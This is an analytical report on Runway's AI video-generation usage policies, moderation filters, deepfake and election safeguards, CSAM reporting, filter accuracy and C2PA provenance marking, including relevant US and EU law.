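# Runway's content moderation, usage policies and safeguards against deepfakes

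## What is Runway, and what does it forbid people to make?

Runway is a New York company that develops AI models for generating and editing video. Its home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, lists three platforms: Creative, a web workspace for making video, images and audio; Dev, which lets programmers call the models from their own software; and Robotics, which simulates environments for testing robots. Runway says more than 60 million people use Creative. In the longer term, the company aims to simulate the physical world. Cristóbal Valenzuela, the cofounder and chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that AI labs had focused too much on imitating the human mind. That same week, Runway was preparing to launch an interactive game product, now called Game Worlds.

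Users of Runway's video tools can start from a written description (text-to-video), a still picture to animate (image-to-video) or existing footage to alter. In March 2026 the company added Characters, which are figures that hold live spoken conversations. Runway builds each one from a single image, which can be a photorealistic human (Runway, 2026). At launch, developers could make custom Characters, and web app users could use ready-made ones. Many of the models Runway offers belong to other companies. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* for autumn 2026 lists ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 Flash, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and an image model from Kling. The Seedance model accepts up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips as reference material.

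These starting points carry different risks. A written prompt alone is a poor way to fake a private person, because it can't specify exactly what her face looks like. Image-to-video can take her face from a single social media photograph, so it can be used to fake classmates, colleagues and former partners. Editing real footage gives a faker still more to work with, since the room, the clothes and most of the movement are already genuine. Characters can also hold a conversation, and McDowell (2026), in *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, a post on Runway's site, warned that a scammer posing as a grandchild becomes far more convincing when the fake can answer questions. He thought that few people would yet mistake a Character for a real person, but that this would change very quickly. Runway did not train the outside models, so it could not filter their training data and has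 to rely on its own rules and checks around them.

A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Some deepfakes are NCII, but a faked campaign speech is not, and NCII also includes genuine intimate photographs shared secretly. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

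Runway can moderate content at two points. Input moderation checks the user's text, image, video or audio before the model generates anything, and output moderation checks the result before the user can see or download it. According to *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), Runway usually scans the prompt and any uploads, generates the clip if they pass, then scans the clip and either blocks or shows it. Live video needs a different arrangement because the viewer sees each frame as it appears.

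### The usage policy

Runway's published usage policy lists what users may not make or attempt to make. This section describes the version dated March 6 (Runway, 2026). ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had recorded no changes to it as of its October 21, 2026 capture. The policy is short and consists mostly of bulleted prohibitions. Runway notes at the end that the list is not exhaustive.

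Runway prohibits sexually explicit content, including sex toys and "certain fetish content", and all adult nudity. It makes no exception for art, medicine or consenting performers. The flat ban blocks some legitimate uses, but a filter only has to recognize a naked body to enforce it. If Runway allowed nudity with consent, it would have to establish who was in every uploaded photograph and what that person had agreed to, which it could hardly do.

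The wording of Runway's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) suggests that it is separate in order to cover failed attempts and changes to existing images. Runway prohibits "attempts to create or modify" such imagery, so a user who uploads a neighbor's photograph and asks for a nude has broken the rule even if a filter stops the request. "Modify" also covers someone who uploads an existing intimate picture to have it altered or animated.

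Runway is less strict about merely suggestive content, which it limits "in some cases". It gives underwear and lingerie as examples but does not say which cases. Some flexibility is sensible, since a clothing advertiser has an ordinary reason to show underwear, but this is the weakest part of the rules on sexual content. The nudity ban does not cover a humiliating deepfake of a real woman in lingerie. The victim would have to rely on the vaguer limit on suggestive content, on the NCII rule if Runway interprets "intimate" broadly enough, or on other parts of the policy, such as the requirement to get permission before using another person's image.

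The rules on children come first in the document and are the strictest. Runway bans anything that shows, aids or encourages the sexual abuse of children, or that sexualizes them. It also bans material that helps with grooming, including content designed to impersonate a minor, and depictions of child abuse or of minors taking part in dangerous acts. The company reports child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that it becomes aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, and indefinitely suspends every associated account. *Foundations for Safe Generative Media*, by Runway's Ghadiyaram (2024), says the company also reported attempts to generate CSAM.

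When a child appears in a scene, Runway applies "a stricter standard" to all the other categories. It does not define that standard, so filmmakers have no written rule to follow, but a violent or suggestive scene that passes with adults may fail with a child in it.

Harassment is harder to police from the content alone because Runway's rule depends on the user's intent. It forbids using the service to make content "with the aim of harassing, bullying, intimidating, defaming, or abusing others". A clip of a teacher stumbling drunk down a corridor could be a scene from a comedy or an attempt to get a real teacher fired, and the frames might be identical. Automated checks can catch slurs or gore, but they can't easily detect harm that depends on who the person is and where the clip will end up. Runway therefore probably enforces this rule mostly after publication, when somebody reports the video.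 The same part of the policy bars content that dehumanizes people over a protected attribute such as race or religion, and content that promotes self-harm, including disordered eating.

On violence, the March text rules out:

- content that depicts, facilitates or promotes terrorism or violent extremism
- graphic violence, and content that incites violence
- gore, with dismemberment, beheadings and exposed organs among the examples
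- depictions or promotion of animal abuse

None of these rules has an exception for fiction, but they don't ban violence as such. A sword fight without much blood, for example, breaks none of them.

Characters and Game Worlds carry extra restrictions. Nobody may base a character on the face or voice of a person under 18, or design a character or game to engage users under 18, including through a childish visual style. Runway also bars characters and games meant to give medical, legal or financial advice, or to imitate professional therapy. McDowell wrote in the launch post that Runway would not permit Characters featuring public figures without authorization. That goes further than the policy, which has no clause on public figures, only general rules on permission and impersonation.

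### What changed between August 2025 and March 2026

The previous text, which Runway (2025) dated August 4, is nearly the same document. The sections on children, on hate and harassment, and on misleading content match word for word. These are the differences:

| Subject | August 4, 2025 | March 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using another person without permission | Covers image and video | Covers image, video and audio |
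| Explicit content, nudity, graphic violence, gore | Bans "depictions of" each | Bans each, without the word "depictions" |
| Products with extra rules | Game Worlds | Characters and Game Worlds |
| A minor's face or voice | No specific rule | No characters based on either |
| Products aimed at under-18s | No such games | No such games or characters |
| Advice and support | No games meant to give emotional support or imitate therapy | No characters or games meant to give medical, legal or financial advice or imitate therapy |

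Most of this follows from Runway's new product, Characters, which launched in the week of March 9, days after the date on the revised policy. Its figures talk, so a permission rule limited to pictures would clearly have left out their voices. Dropping "depictions of" looks like a stylistic edit, though the shorter wording covers sound more naturally.

Runway's 2025 text prohibited games meant to provide "emotional support". The 2026 text drops that ban and does not apply one to Characters, so a companion character that does not imitate a therapist now breaks no specific rule. The timing is odd, because McDowell warned in the week Characters launched that an always available, always attentive avatar could replace human connection for lonely or vulnerable users. A plausible explanation is that the old wording was too broad for Characters, since a customer-service character that calms an upset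 caller is giving a kind of emotional support.

### The November 2026 change and the complaint behind it

On November 12, 2026, Runway announced a more permissive policy on fictional violence. According to *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), a gen-ai.news newsletter summary of a Runway post with the same title, the company now explicitly allows sword fights, gunfights and horror sequences, provided they stop short of content designed to cause real-world harm. The limits on non-consensual scenarios and on sexualizing minors have not changed. Users can also report moderation errors, whether Runway blocked something acceptable or allowed something it should have blocked.

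It is unclear whether Runway rewrote the policy or only explained it. The newsletter describes the post both as an update that permits more and as a clarification, and quotes no new clause. "Clarification" fits better for sword fights and shootouts, since the March text never banned them and only the filters had to change. But Gen-ai.news says the policy still bans graphic gore "without context", whereas the March text bans beheadings and exposed organs in any context. If the newsletter is right, horror directors can now show some gore that was previously banned. The reporting tool is less new than it sounds, because Runway's *Generation Troubleshooting*, a help-center index, already listed an article on giving feedback about improper moderation warnings.

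Gen-ai.news interpreted the update as a response to filmmakers who found moderation inconsistent or too strict for ordinary genre work. Ghadiyaram reported in 2024 that Runway's in-house filter wrongly blocked 2.8% of acceptable material in the company's own tests, compared with 5.6% for the best outside service it had tried. The rate was likely higher for action films, because fight scenes come closer to breaking the rules than the average clip does. According to Runway's developer page *Content Moderation System*, a blocked generation costs as many credits as a successful one, and too many blocked requests lead to suspension.

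Runway tells users on its help page *Why is my input getting content moderated?* that it cannot exempt an account or a subject from moderation, whatever the intent of the work, and that its support team cannot switch moderation off. The petition *Demand Equal Access to AI Creative Tools for Independent Creators*, addressed to generative AI platforms, alleges that major studios get private models and lighter moderation. The allegation is about the industry, so it is weak evidence about Runway, but the help page leaves open what a studio might negotiate in a contract.

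Still, there is a decent case for refusing exemptions. Runway cannot verify a stated intention, and a user planning to abuse someone can describe a short film as fluently as a director. An exempted account would also be a target for theft. And wrongly blocking a scene is the less serious error, because the filmmaker loses time and credits, whereas an intimate fake of a real person may keep circulating long after its maker has lost the account.

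That last argument is strong for NCII and CSAM but much weaker for a duel between invented characters, which has no victim. Runway says it aims to preserve creative freedom while preventing content that is "inherently harmful", a description that never fitted staged violence well. Relaxing the rules on violence and leaving the sexual rules alone seems about right. A realistic shooting with a real person's face on the victim is a harder case, because if gunfights are acceptable in principle, stopping that clip depends more heavily on the rules about likeness.

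### The laws on sexual deepfakes

Runway's rules are terms of service, and until recently few laws banned the same things. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether they are real photographs or AI-made "digital forgeries". Since May 2026 it has also required certain platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

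Neither part fits Runway well. The crime is publishing the image or threatening to, so it applies to the user who posts a clip rather than the company whose model produced it. The removal duty applies mainly to services that primarily provide the public with a forum for user-generated content. Runway is primarily a production tool, so on a plain reading it falls outside that definition, though a large public gallery of users' clips would make that less certain.

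An amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans AI "nudification" apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude, and extends to AI-generated CSAM. The amendment entered into force in July 2026, and the ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The Act binds providers that put a system on the EU market regardless of location, so being based in New York does not exempt Runway. The ban most obviously targets apps built to undress people. Runway is in a better position because it sells a general-purpose generator and forbids that use, but its legal exposure probably depends on how well its safeguards work in practice.

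## How does Runway detect and block forbidden content?

Runway's safeguards start with filtering its training data. The company then uses post-training (further training after the main run) to teach the model to avoid some kinds of harmful output. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), Runway matches files against known abuse material and uses classifiers (models that sort content into categories, here allowed or forbidden) and large language models to keep sexual content involving adults or children out of the training data.

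Runway's models can still generate nudity, although filtering almost all of it out of their training data should make them bad at it. McDowell acknowledged that some borderline requests produced bare nipples when the company tested its live video system this year.

Runway also red-teams its models before launch, trying by hand and with automated tools to make them produce forbidden content. It does this for CSAM only "to the extent legally permissible", presumably because making such images is a crime even for a tester. Runway therefore can't measure this risk by asking a model for CSAM and counting how often the model produces it.

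### From prompt to finished clip

Runway checks each request before generation and the clip afterward. The second check is necessary because a non-sexual photograph of a woman and a non-sexual prompt for a video of her dancing can still produce a clip in which her clothes come off, whether or not the user intended it.

Runway's technical documentation page *Task Failures* lists one family of error codes for rejected inputs and another for rejected outputs. The codes are a rough guide. If several inputs break the rules, the developer learns only about the first one tested, and Runway warns that a request with no prompt text can return a code for rejected text. A separate code indicates a fault in the input moderation itself. The request then fails, so no video is made from unchecked inputs, and the developer may try again later.

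The web app shows users a plainer message that names the offending input and the category of forbidden content, according to Runway's *Why am I receiving errors when trying to generate?* The user can change the input or send feedback, but feedback does not unblock the original, and repeatedly trying the same input can lead to suspension. Naming the category helps honest users fix mistakes, but it also helps people looking for gaps in the filters, which is one reason Runway needs penalties as well.

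Runway says people review user reports, suspension appeals and everything its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It describes the rest of its moderation as mainly automated, so staff probably never see most blocked requests.

Runway's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) gives the company the right to review inputs and outputs but no obligation to do so, and disclaims any duty to screen content in advance. Runway could therefore drop any of these checks without breaking its agreement with users.

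### Child sexual abuse material

Runway checks everything users upload against databases of known CSAM using hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* compares a perceptual hash to a digital fingerprint. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes the file but barely changes its perceptual hash, so software can recognize a copy without the company keeping a collection of illegal images. For video, Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety tools, hashes each visually distinct scene. Runway does not say whose tools or databases it uses.

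The best-known US hash list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding the hash. NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

Hash matching can't find new material, including anything a model has just generated. Runway therefore also uses a classifier trained to recognize previously unknown CSAM in uploads, and others to detect attempts to create it. Classifiers rely on appearance and make mistakes, so staff review flagged content and report any CSAM they confirm. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM once they know about it.

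Runway made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, according to McDowell's child-safety post. This is the company's own count, which could be checked against the totals for each company that NCMEC publishes separately. It is a tiny fraction of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year, most of which came from a handful of large companies.

The 516 reports do not measure how much abuse material people make with Runway. A low count could mean that few users try, or that the filters miss many who do. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a company may also tick the form's "Generative AI" box for different things, including an upload, a written prompt, a generated image or a file found in training data. Amazon filed about 380,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. All of them were matches in training data and none involved AI-generated material, though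 many people thought they showed a surge in AI-made images. Runway also hash-matches its training data, so its 516 reports could include such matches.

NCMEC named twelve companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, gave too little information to locate the offense. Runway is not among the twelve. If Runway's own count of its reports is right, at least half of them had enough information for NCMEC to work out which police force should get them.

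### How accurate is the filter?

Runway published accuracy figures for its visual filter in October 2024, when Ghadiyaram compared it with the best outside service the company had tested:

| | Runway's filter | Best outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of forbidden items caught) | 88% | 79% |
| False-positive rate (share of allowed items blocked) | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| F1 | 83% | 70% |
| Precision (share of blocked items that were forbidden), derived | about 79% | about 63% |

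Ghadiyaram did not give precision, but it follows from the other figures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), an average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and so P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

For Runway's filter that is 0.83 × 0.88 / (1.76 − 0.83), or about 0.79.

On these numbers, Runway's filter was clearly better, with half as many wrongful blocks and a little over half as many misses as the outside service. But Runway did not publish the test set or say which categories it covered, only that the models had not seen the data before. A filter with an overall recall of 88% could catch 98% of nudity but only 60% of gore, or the reverse. The comparison may also have favored Runway's filter. Runway presumably trained it on its own definition of forbidden content and scored both filters by that definition, although the outside service had been trained on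 a different one.

The share of forbidden items in the test can be calculated from each filter's recall, false-positive rate and precision. For both filters, it is between 10% and 11%. Forbidden requests are probably much rarer in real traffic, and precision falls quickly as they become rarer.

To see how quickly, take a million requests and apply the 2024 rates. The traffic here is invented, and the arithmetic is not Runway's:

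| Share of requests forbidden | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88,000 | 12,000 | 25,200 | 78% |
| 1% | 8,800 | 1,200 | about 27,700 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 880 | 120 | about 28,000 | 3% |

When 1% of requests are forbidden, about three out of four blocked requests are acceptable. The filter's error rates are unchanged, but there are 99 allowed requests for every forbidden one, and the filter wrongly blocks 2.8% of them.

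The real results will differ because Runway doesn't publish the true share of forbidden requests, and these figures come from a two-year-old version of the filter that judged only images and video. A request also has to pass more than one check. If two checks had these same rates and erred independently, the 1,200 misses would drop to 144, but wrongful blocks would nearly double to about 54,700. Independence is too generous an assumption, since a classifier that misjudges an uploaded photograph will often misjudge a video of the same scene. Extra checks probably catch more forbidden requests than one filter would, but fewer than that calculation suggests, and also block more innocent users.

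### Live video

In September 2026 Runway was preparing models that stream video while the user is still prompting. Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) contrasts this with the usual process, in which users enter a prompt and wait for a finished clip. With streaming, viewers see the video before Runway can scan all of it, so the final check comes too late to block it.

McDowell described the replacement, which Runway had designed and tested. The input check stays but has to run faster. While the video plays, the system sends frames to a classifier and stops the stream if the classifier detects forbidden content. Runway then scans the full video before the user can download or share it, since frames that look harmless individually may be harmful together.

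The classifier is CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi. It takes a written policy along with the content and outputs 1 if the content falls under the policy and 0 if it doesn't, whereas many moderation models have a fixed list of categories built in. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method behind it, Contradictory Example Training. The model is trained on the same content with opposite labels under different policies, so it has to use the policy rather than memorize which content is bad. This should suit Runway, because when it relaxes a rule, as it did for fictional violence in November, it can rewrite the policy instead of retraining the classifier.

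CoPE-B is fast because it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters on each pass and answers in a single step. The safety review takes less than half a second on average. The model's accuracy on Runway's frames is unknown. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the model card for the version that handles images, reports scores for text only and says that no standard image benchmark yet exists for this type of classifier. On text, that version caught 98% of the sexual content but only 56% of the violent content, and those rates may not hold for images. Zentropi also advises against relying on the model without human review when the stakes are high, but a live stream leaves no time for such review.

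Runway admits that in its tests, borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped, although the input check blocked the most problematic content. McDowell puts the exposure at under a second in one place and under half a second in another. Half a second is twelve frames at the usual film rate, and because the figure is an average, some scans may take longer.

A flash of nudity in live video hardly matters in a fantasy scene, but it matters a good deal if the body has a classmate's face, because one frame is enough for a humiliating still. A check before download doesn't stop the user from recording the screen. Preventing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in live video therefore depends mostly on the input check.

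### Suspensions, appeals and charges

A filter that misses 12% of forbidden requests is weak against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, a user who made five attempts would have a 47% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, but a persistent user can vary the wording and the picture until something works. To counter this, Runway automatically suspends users who repeatedly trigger moderation or who upload unlawful content.

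Runway does not publish how many blocks lead to suspension, or say whether it counts blocks or measures their share of a user's requests. A simple count would put heavy users at greater risk of wrongful suspension. At the 2024 false-positive rate, an editor who makes 500 acceptable clips in a month would get about 14 wrongful blocks.

A suspended user can appeal by email. If Runway rejects the appeal, it cancels the plan without a refund and the user loses access to the account and everything stored in it, according to Runway's *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations*. The terms of use also forbid the user from opening another account. This is harsh for a professional with an unfinished project on the site, and Runway could easily soften it by letting users export work that broke no rule, while still locking the accounts of people who upload CSAM.

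Runway's *Enterprise Services Terms* (2026) allow large customers to request an export of their content for 30 days after their contract ends. If Runway ends the contract because of a serious breach, the customer still owes the unpaid fees for the rest of the term.

A developer's single account may carry requests from thousands of strangers who use the app, and a few abusive users could get the whole app suspended. Runway advises developers to add their own moderation before calling its service if they need it, which in effect makes them responsible for the first check.

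Runway now charges developers the full price for blocked generations. An earlier version of its developer rules, *Content Moderation*, said that the company refunded those credits but that this could change. At the 12 credits per second that Runway's *API Changelog & Updates* lists for one Kling model, a blocked ten-second clip would cost 120 credits. Charging discourages people from probing the filter, and Runway has already used computing power by the time it blocks a finished clip. The second reason doesn't apply to requests blocked at the input check, before any video exists, but the rule makes no exception for them. Developers also pay when Runway blocks acceptable work by mistake, so a false-positive rate of 2.8% would make acceptable work cost them about 3% more than the listed price.

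### When the model belongs to another company

Runway controls fewer of the layers around models from outside companies such as Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, the maker of Kling:

| Layer | Runway's own model | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and post-training | Runway | The other company |
| Check on prompts and uploads | Runway | Runway, plus any filter the other company runs |
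| Check on the finished clip | Runway | Runway, plus any filter the other company runs |
| Suspension of the Runway account | Runway | Runway |

The entries for Runway's checks on outside models are based on general statements. Runway says that it scans inputs and outputs. It makes no exception for outside models and describes no separate process for them. Runway's *Enterprise FAQ* (2026) covers security reviews, data protection and the administrator's power to switch off individual models, but not moderation. Runway's account of red teaming refers to "our models", so it is unclear whether the company red-teams a ByteDance model before offering it.

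Some outside companies run their own filters. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes built-in safety features for its video model, Veo, including an assessment of prompts. A second company's filter may catch what Runway's misses, but Runway warns that it gets limited diagnostic information from outside providers, so users may not learn why an input failed.

Runway's output check probably matters most here, since it can block nudity whatever the outside model learned in training. Ghadiyaram said that the in-house filter worked well on both real and AI-generated images, but the 2024 test predates the outside models Runway now sells. Runway also can't loosen another company's filter, so Google or ByteDance may still refuse to generate a sword fight that Runway's rules now allow.

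## What does Runway do about deepfakes of real people and election deception?

Runway has no rule specifically about deepfakes, but three general rules in its March 2026 usage policy apply to them. Runway forbids using another person's image, video or audio without permission. It forbids impersonating a person or organization, or misrepresenting one's affiliation with them. It also forbids using the service to "defraud, scam, or deliberately mislead others".

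These rules overlap, but each covers cases the others don't. An obvious joke clip of a colleague breaks the permission rule if she never agreed to it, even though it fools nobody. A fabricated news report about a riot at a polling station can break the deception rule without showing any identifiable person.

The permission rule is clearest when a user uploads a photograph. A user who only types a senator's name has not used an image of her in the ordinary sense, even if the model produces her face. Runway probably means the rule to cover generated likenesses too, but doesn't say so.

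### Elections

The March text mentions neither elections nor public figures, so political deepfakes fall under the same general rules as other deepfakes. Runway's August 2025 text had no election clause either, and the November 2026 update concerned fictional violence. It is unclear whether the policy in force during the 2024 US campaign had such a clause.

Some other AI companies have more explicit rules about political use. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans election interference, efforts to discourage voting, and campaigning, including mass-producing messages for or against a candidate. Runway's rules, by contrast, would let a campaign make an honest advertisement.

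*Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, outlines what a full election clause might contain. It recommends banning realistic content that deceptively depicts political figures or events, including protests and election fraud that never happened. The ban would protect at least national and statewide candidates and officeholders. The paper also recommends banning false information about when, where or how to vote and, at least in the short term, the use of the tools for campaigning.

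Runway's deception rule already covers most of the deceptive material on that list. The word "deliberately" makes the rule hard to enforce, because a filter can't observe the user's purpose. Harper recognized the same problem in his own proposal and advised companies that cannot yet separate deceptive from non-deceptive depictions to consider banning realistic depictions of political figures more broadly. That would be easier to enforce but would also block a good deal of satire.

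A ban on campaigning would also probably hurt challengers more than incumbents. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked for AI-generated text and images on the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 US candidates from 2023 to 2025, and found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more of it than incumbents' did. A narrower clause against fabricated candidate statements and false voting information seems the better addition to Runway's policy. It would make the rule clear to users and reviewers without taking a cheap production tool away from campaigns that use it honestly.

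State law doesn't fill the gap very well. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, 26 US states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it. Most apply only in the 30 to 120 days before an election, and their scope is uncertain because of the lack of litigation. Campaigns in those states did not produce measurably less AI content overall, but this is a weak test of the laws because the study also counted harmless AI content and did not examine video.

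Runway also did not sign the main industry pledge on the subject. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. They promised, among other things, to assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content, try to detect it on their platforms, and tell the public how they deal with it. The accord covers AI fakes of candidates and election officials, and false voting information.

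Runway's absence was notable because its product was already on sale. Shortly before the November 2024 election, Nover reported for GZERO Media that OpenAI and Meta were still limiting their video models to small groups of testers, particularly because they worried about disinformation. Runway and its competitor Pika had released theirs to the public.

However, Runway's filters matter more than its absence from the accord, because a signature proves little by itself. X signed, but when the Tow Center later asked six AI generators to place fifteen well-known people at a protest, Columbia Journalism Review described the results from Grok, the chatbot built into X, as "anything goes".

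### What a filter can know about a person

A company can block uploads showing famous people by collecting reference photographs of them, converting each face into a list of numbers, and checking whether the numbers for an uploaded face are close to a match. Names in prompts are easier to catch. Runway has not published its method, but any method like this can only recognize people on a reference list, which doesn't include private people.

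No classifier can determine from a photograph whether it is being used with permission, because the photograph is the same either way. Runway could ask the person in the picture to record a live selfie, which would work for someone animating her own face. It would be slow for a director with a large cast and impossible for historical footage.

Suppose a user takes a US senator's portrait from her official website and generates a video of her announcing that she is quitting the race. This breaks all three rules, because the user has no permission, is impersonating her, and intends to mislead voters. A filter is most likely to catch a case like this, since her face is famous and the check can run before any video exists. It is less likely to catch a deepfake of a state senator, whose face may not be on any list.

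A comedian might use the same portrait to make a video of the senator singing an apology to a potted plant. Nobody is likely to believe it, so the deception rule doesn't apply, and the impersonation rule probably doesn't either. But Runway's permission rule has no exception for parody. Read literally, it requires the senator's permission for any joke that uses her picture. A face filter would block both the comedian and the forger, since they uploaded the same photograph. Allowing parody also carries some risk, because someone else can cut the caption off a less absurd clip and repost it as real.

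The third user uploads a classmate's photograph and makes her appear to insult a teacher. This breaks the permission rule and the ban on harassment, but the filter can't identify her and detects only a young woman talking. If she looks like a child, Runway applies its stricter standard, but an insult may still pass. The filter is more likely to catch a sexual fake, because it can detect nudity without identifying her. If the fake isn't sexual, she mostly has to rely on finding the clip and reporting it, and her classmates may have seen it by then.

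### The public figure threshold

On October 7, 2024, four weeks before the US election, Ghadiyaram wrote that part of Runway's safety work had focused on safeguards against content depicting "known personalities". She didn't say who counted as one or how often the safeguards worked. The accuracy figures in the same post are for the general visual filter, with no separate result for famous faces.

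Runway now lets developers loosen this safeguard through a setting called the public figure threshold, which has two values, "auto" (the default) and "low". Runware, a company that resells access to the models, says in its documentation, *Runway*, that "auto" chooses a suitable threshold based on the content, while "low" filters less strictly and may allow more recognizable public figures. Neither value turns the check off or makes it stricter than the default.

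The setting works with several of Runway's video models. *RunwayML Gen-4.5*, a page from another reseller, Cloudflare, includes a sample request that sets it to "low" for a video of a press conference with several speakers at podiums. Cloudflare also lists the setting for Aleph 2, which edits existing video and so could alter genuine footage of a politician.

Runway doesn't let support staff exempt anyone from moderation, but developers can use a setting to relax the check for public figures on individual requests. These policies don't strictly contradict each other, because the setting leaves the checks in place. Its definition mentions only public figures, so the checks for nudity and child abuse should be unaffected. The combination is still awkward, because a programmer can relax a check without explaining why, while a satirist using the web app can't get an exemption even if she explains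 her project to support.

Any developer with access to the interface appears able to use the "low" setting. Runway tells developers who want less strict blocking to add it, and does not ask for a press credential, a license from the person shown or advance approval. The terms of use let customers who have bought access to the interface build it into their own public apps, as long as the apps display "Powered by Runway". Someone using such an app could therefore get the looser filter without choosing it.

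There are good reasons to offer the setting. A satirist needs a recognizable target, and a news organization may want to show how a faked speech works. An actor may have licensed her likeness to a studio, in which case blocking her face protects nobody. The setting may also help with more ordinary prompts. Cloudflare's sample prompt names no one, but a model asked for a press conference may invent a speaker who resembles a real politician, and a strict filter would then block an innocent clip.

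None of this requires Runway to make the setting available to everyone. A forger can choose "low" as easily as a satirist, and Runway often won't know which one is using a developer's app. The permission rule still applies at either value, but once a clip has passed the recognition check, Runway has to enforce the rule through other filters, reports and suspensions. It would be better to reserve "low" for developers who have identified themselves and described their use, and to have a quick way to withdraw it. This would delay small satirists, but that seems better than giving the same access to anyone who wants to make a fake video of a candidate.

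### Can viewers tell?

If a fake gets past the filters, viewers will have trouble spotting it. In January 2026 Runway published a study of Gen-4.5, then its newest model. Runway's chief technology officer, Anastasis Germanidis, told The Information that the idea for the study came when the company's employees began struggling to tell generated clips from real ones.

According to Runway's *The Turing Reel*, the company took stock footage of faces, full-body human movement, animals, nature and cities. It gave the first frame of each real video to Gen-4.5, which generated a continuation. Runway generated each clip once, with default settings and no editing, then trimmed the real and generated clips to five seconds and matched their resolution. Each of 1,043 participants saw ten real and ten generated clips in random order, with up to ten seconds of viewing time per clip.

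They judged 57.1% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. They did about equally well on real clips (58.0%) and generated ones (56.1%). Their accuracy was 58% to 65% on clips of people, but only 45% to 47% on clips of animals and architecture.

Runway also reported that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the difference. It counted people as successful if they got at least 15 of the 20 right, and 99 people did. About 2% of participants, or 22 people, would reach that score by guessing. If every participant had a 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 83 would reach it, so the 99 successes are only slight evidence of a skilled minority. The threshold was also high for such a short test, since someone able to judge 65% of clips correctly would miss it about three times in four. The 57.1% average is therefore more useful than the 90% figure.

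Runway had a commercial interest in this result, because realistic output helps sell its model. The design also favored realism by starting every generated clip from a real frame. But the test was otherwise conservative, because someone making a deepfake can generate twenty versions and post the best, and people scrolling through social media aren't looking for fakes as the participants were. The clips came from stock footage, so the study doesn't show how well people would judge clips of a senator whose mannerisms they know. The result is still strong enough to show that viewers can't be relied on to spot fakes of strangers in short clips. Runway reached much the same conclusion, calling detection "an inadequate strategy for trust and verification".

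### How Runway marks its videos

The alternative is to attach information about a clip's origin when the model makes it. Runway says that all its outputs carry C2PA metadata. C2PA is a standard for recording a media file's history, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) and an earlier explainer by C2PA (2025) describe how it works. For a newly generated video, the steps are roughly these:

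1. The generator writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They record when the tool created the video, which tool it was, and a standard code meaning that a trained AI model made it.
2. The generator computes a cryptographic hash of the video and adds it to the assertions. Unlike a perceptual hash, this kind changes if the data changes at all.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
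4. It stores the whole record, usually inside the video file.
5. Later, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and checks whether the signer's certificate traces back to an authority that C2PA trusts.

The standard also lets a generator record the prompt and any reference images. That could help investigators trace a fake to a classmate's photograph, but it would also attach her photograph, or a reference to it, to every copy of the fake.

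If all the checks pass, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. The viewer still has to trust the signer, because a valid signature doesn't make the record's statements true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, distinguishes a file's history from whether the file truthfully represents real events. A Runway record can show that a clip of a senator came from an AI model, but not whether she agreed to it or ever said the words in it. A missing record doesn't prove that a clip is real or fake, since plenty of genuine footage has none.

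Records are easily lost or invalidated. When a social media platform compresses a video or changes its resolution, the data no longer matches the old hash. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt the records. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that users can also delete them on purpose. Recording the screen produces a new file without a record.

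An invisible watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is a faint pattern in the picture. Under C2PA's optional system, the watermark can contain an identifier that software uses to find a stored copy of the missing metadata. In Runway's 2024 statement, Ghadiyaram wrote that Runway adds invisible watermarks to every generation, "thereby retaining evidence in the metadata", but a watermark does not by itself put anything in the metadata. Runway may have used both, or Ghadiyaram may have used "watermark" loosely to mean C2PA metadata.

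Later evidence favors the loose reading, at least for video. TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality* reported in January 2026 that Runway's videos carried identifying metadata by default but the company was still working on reliable watermarks. Runway's safety page names only C2PA as its provenance signal.

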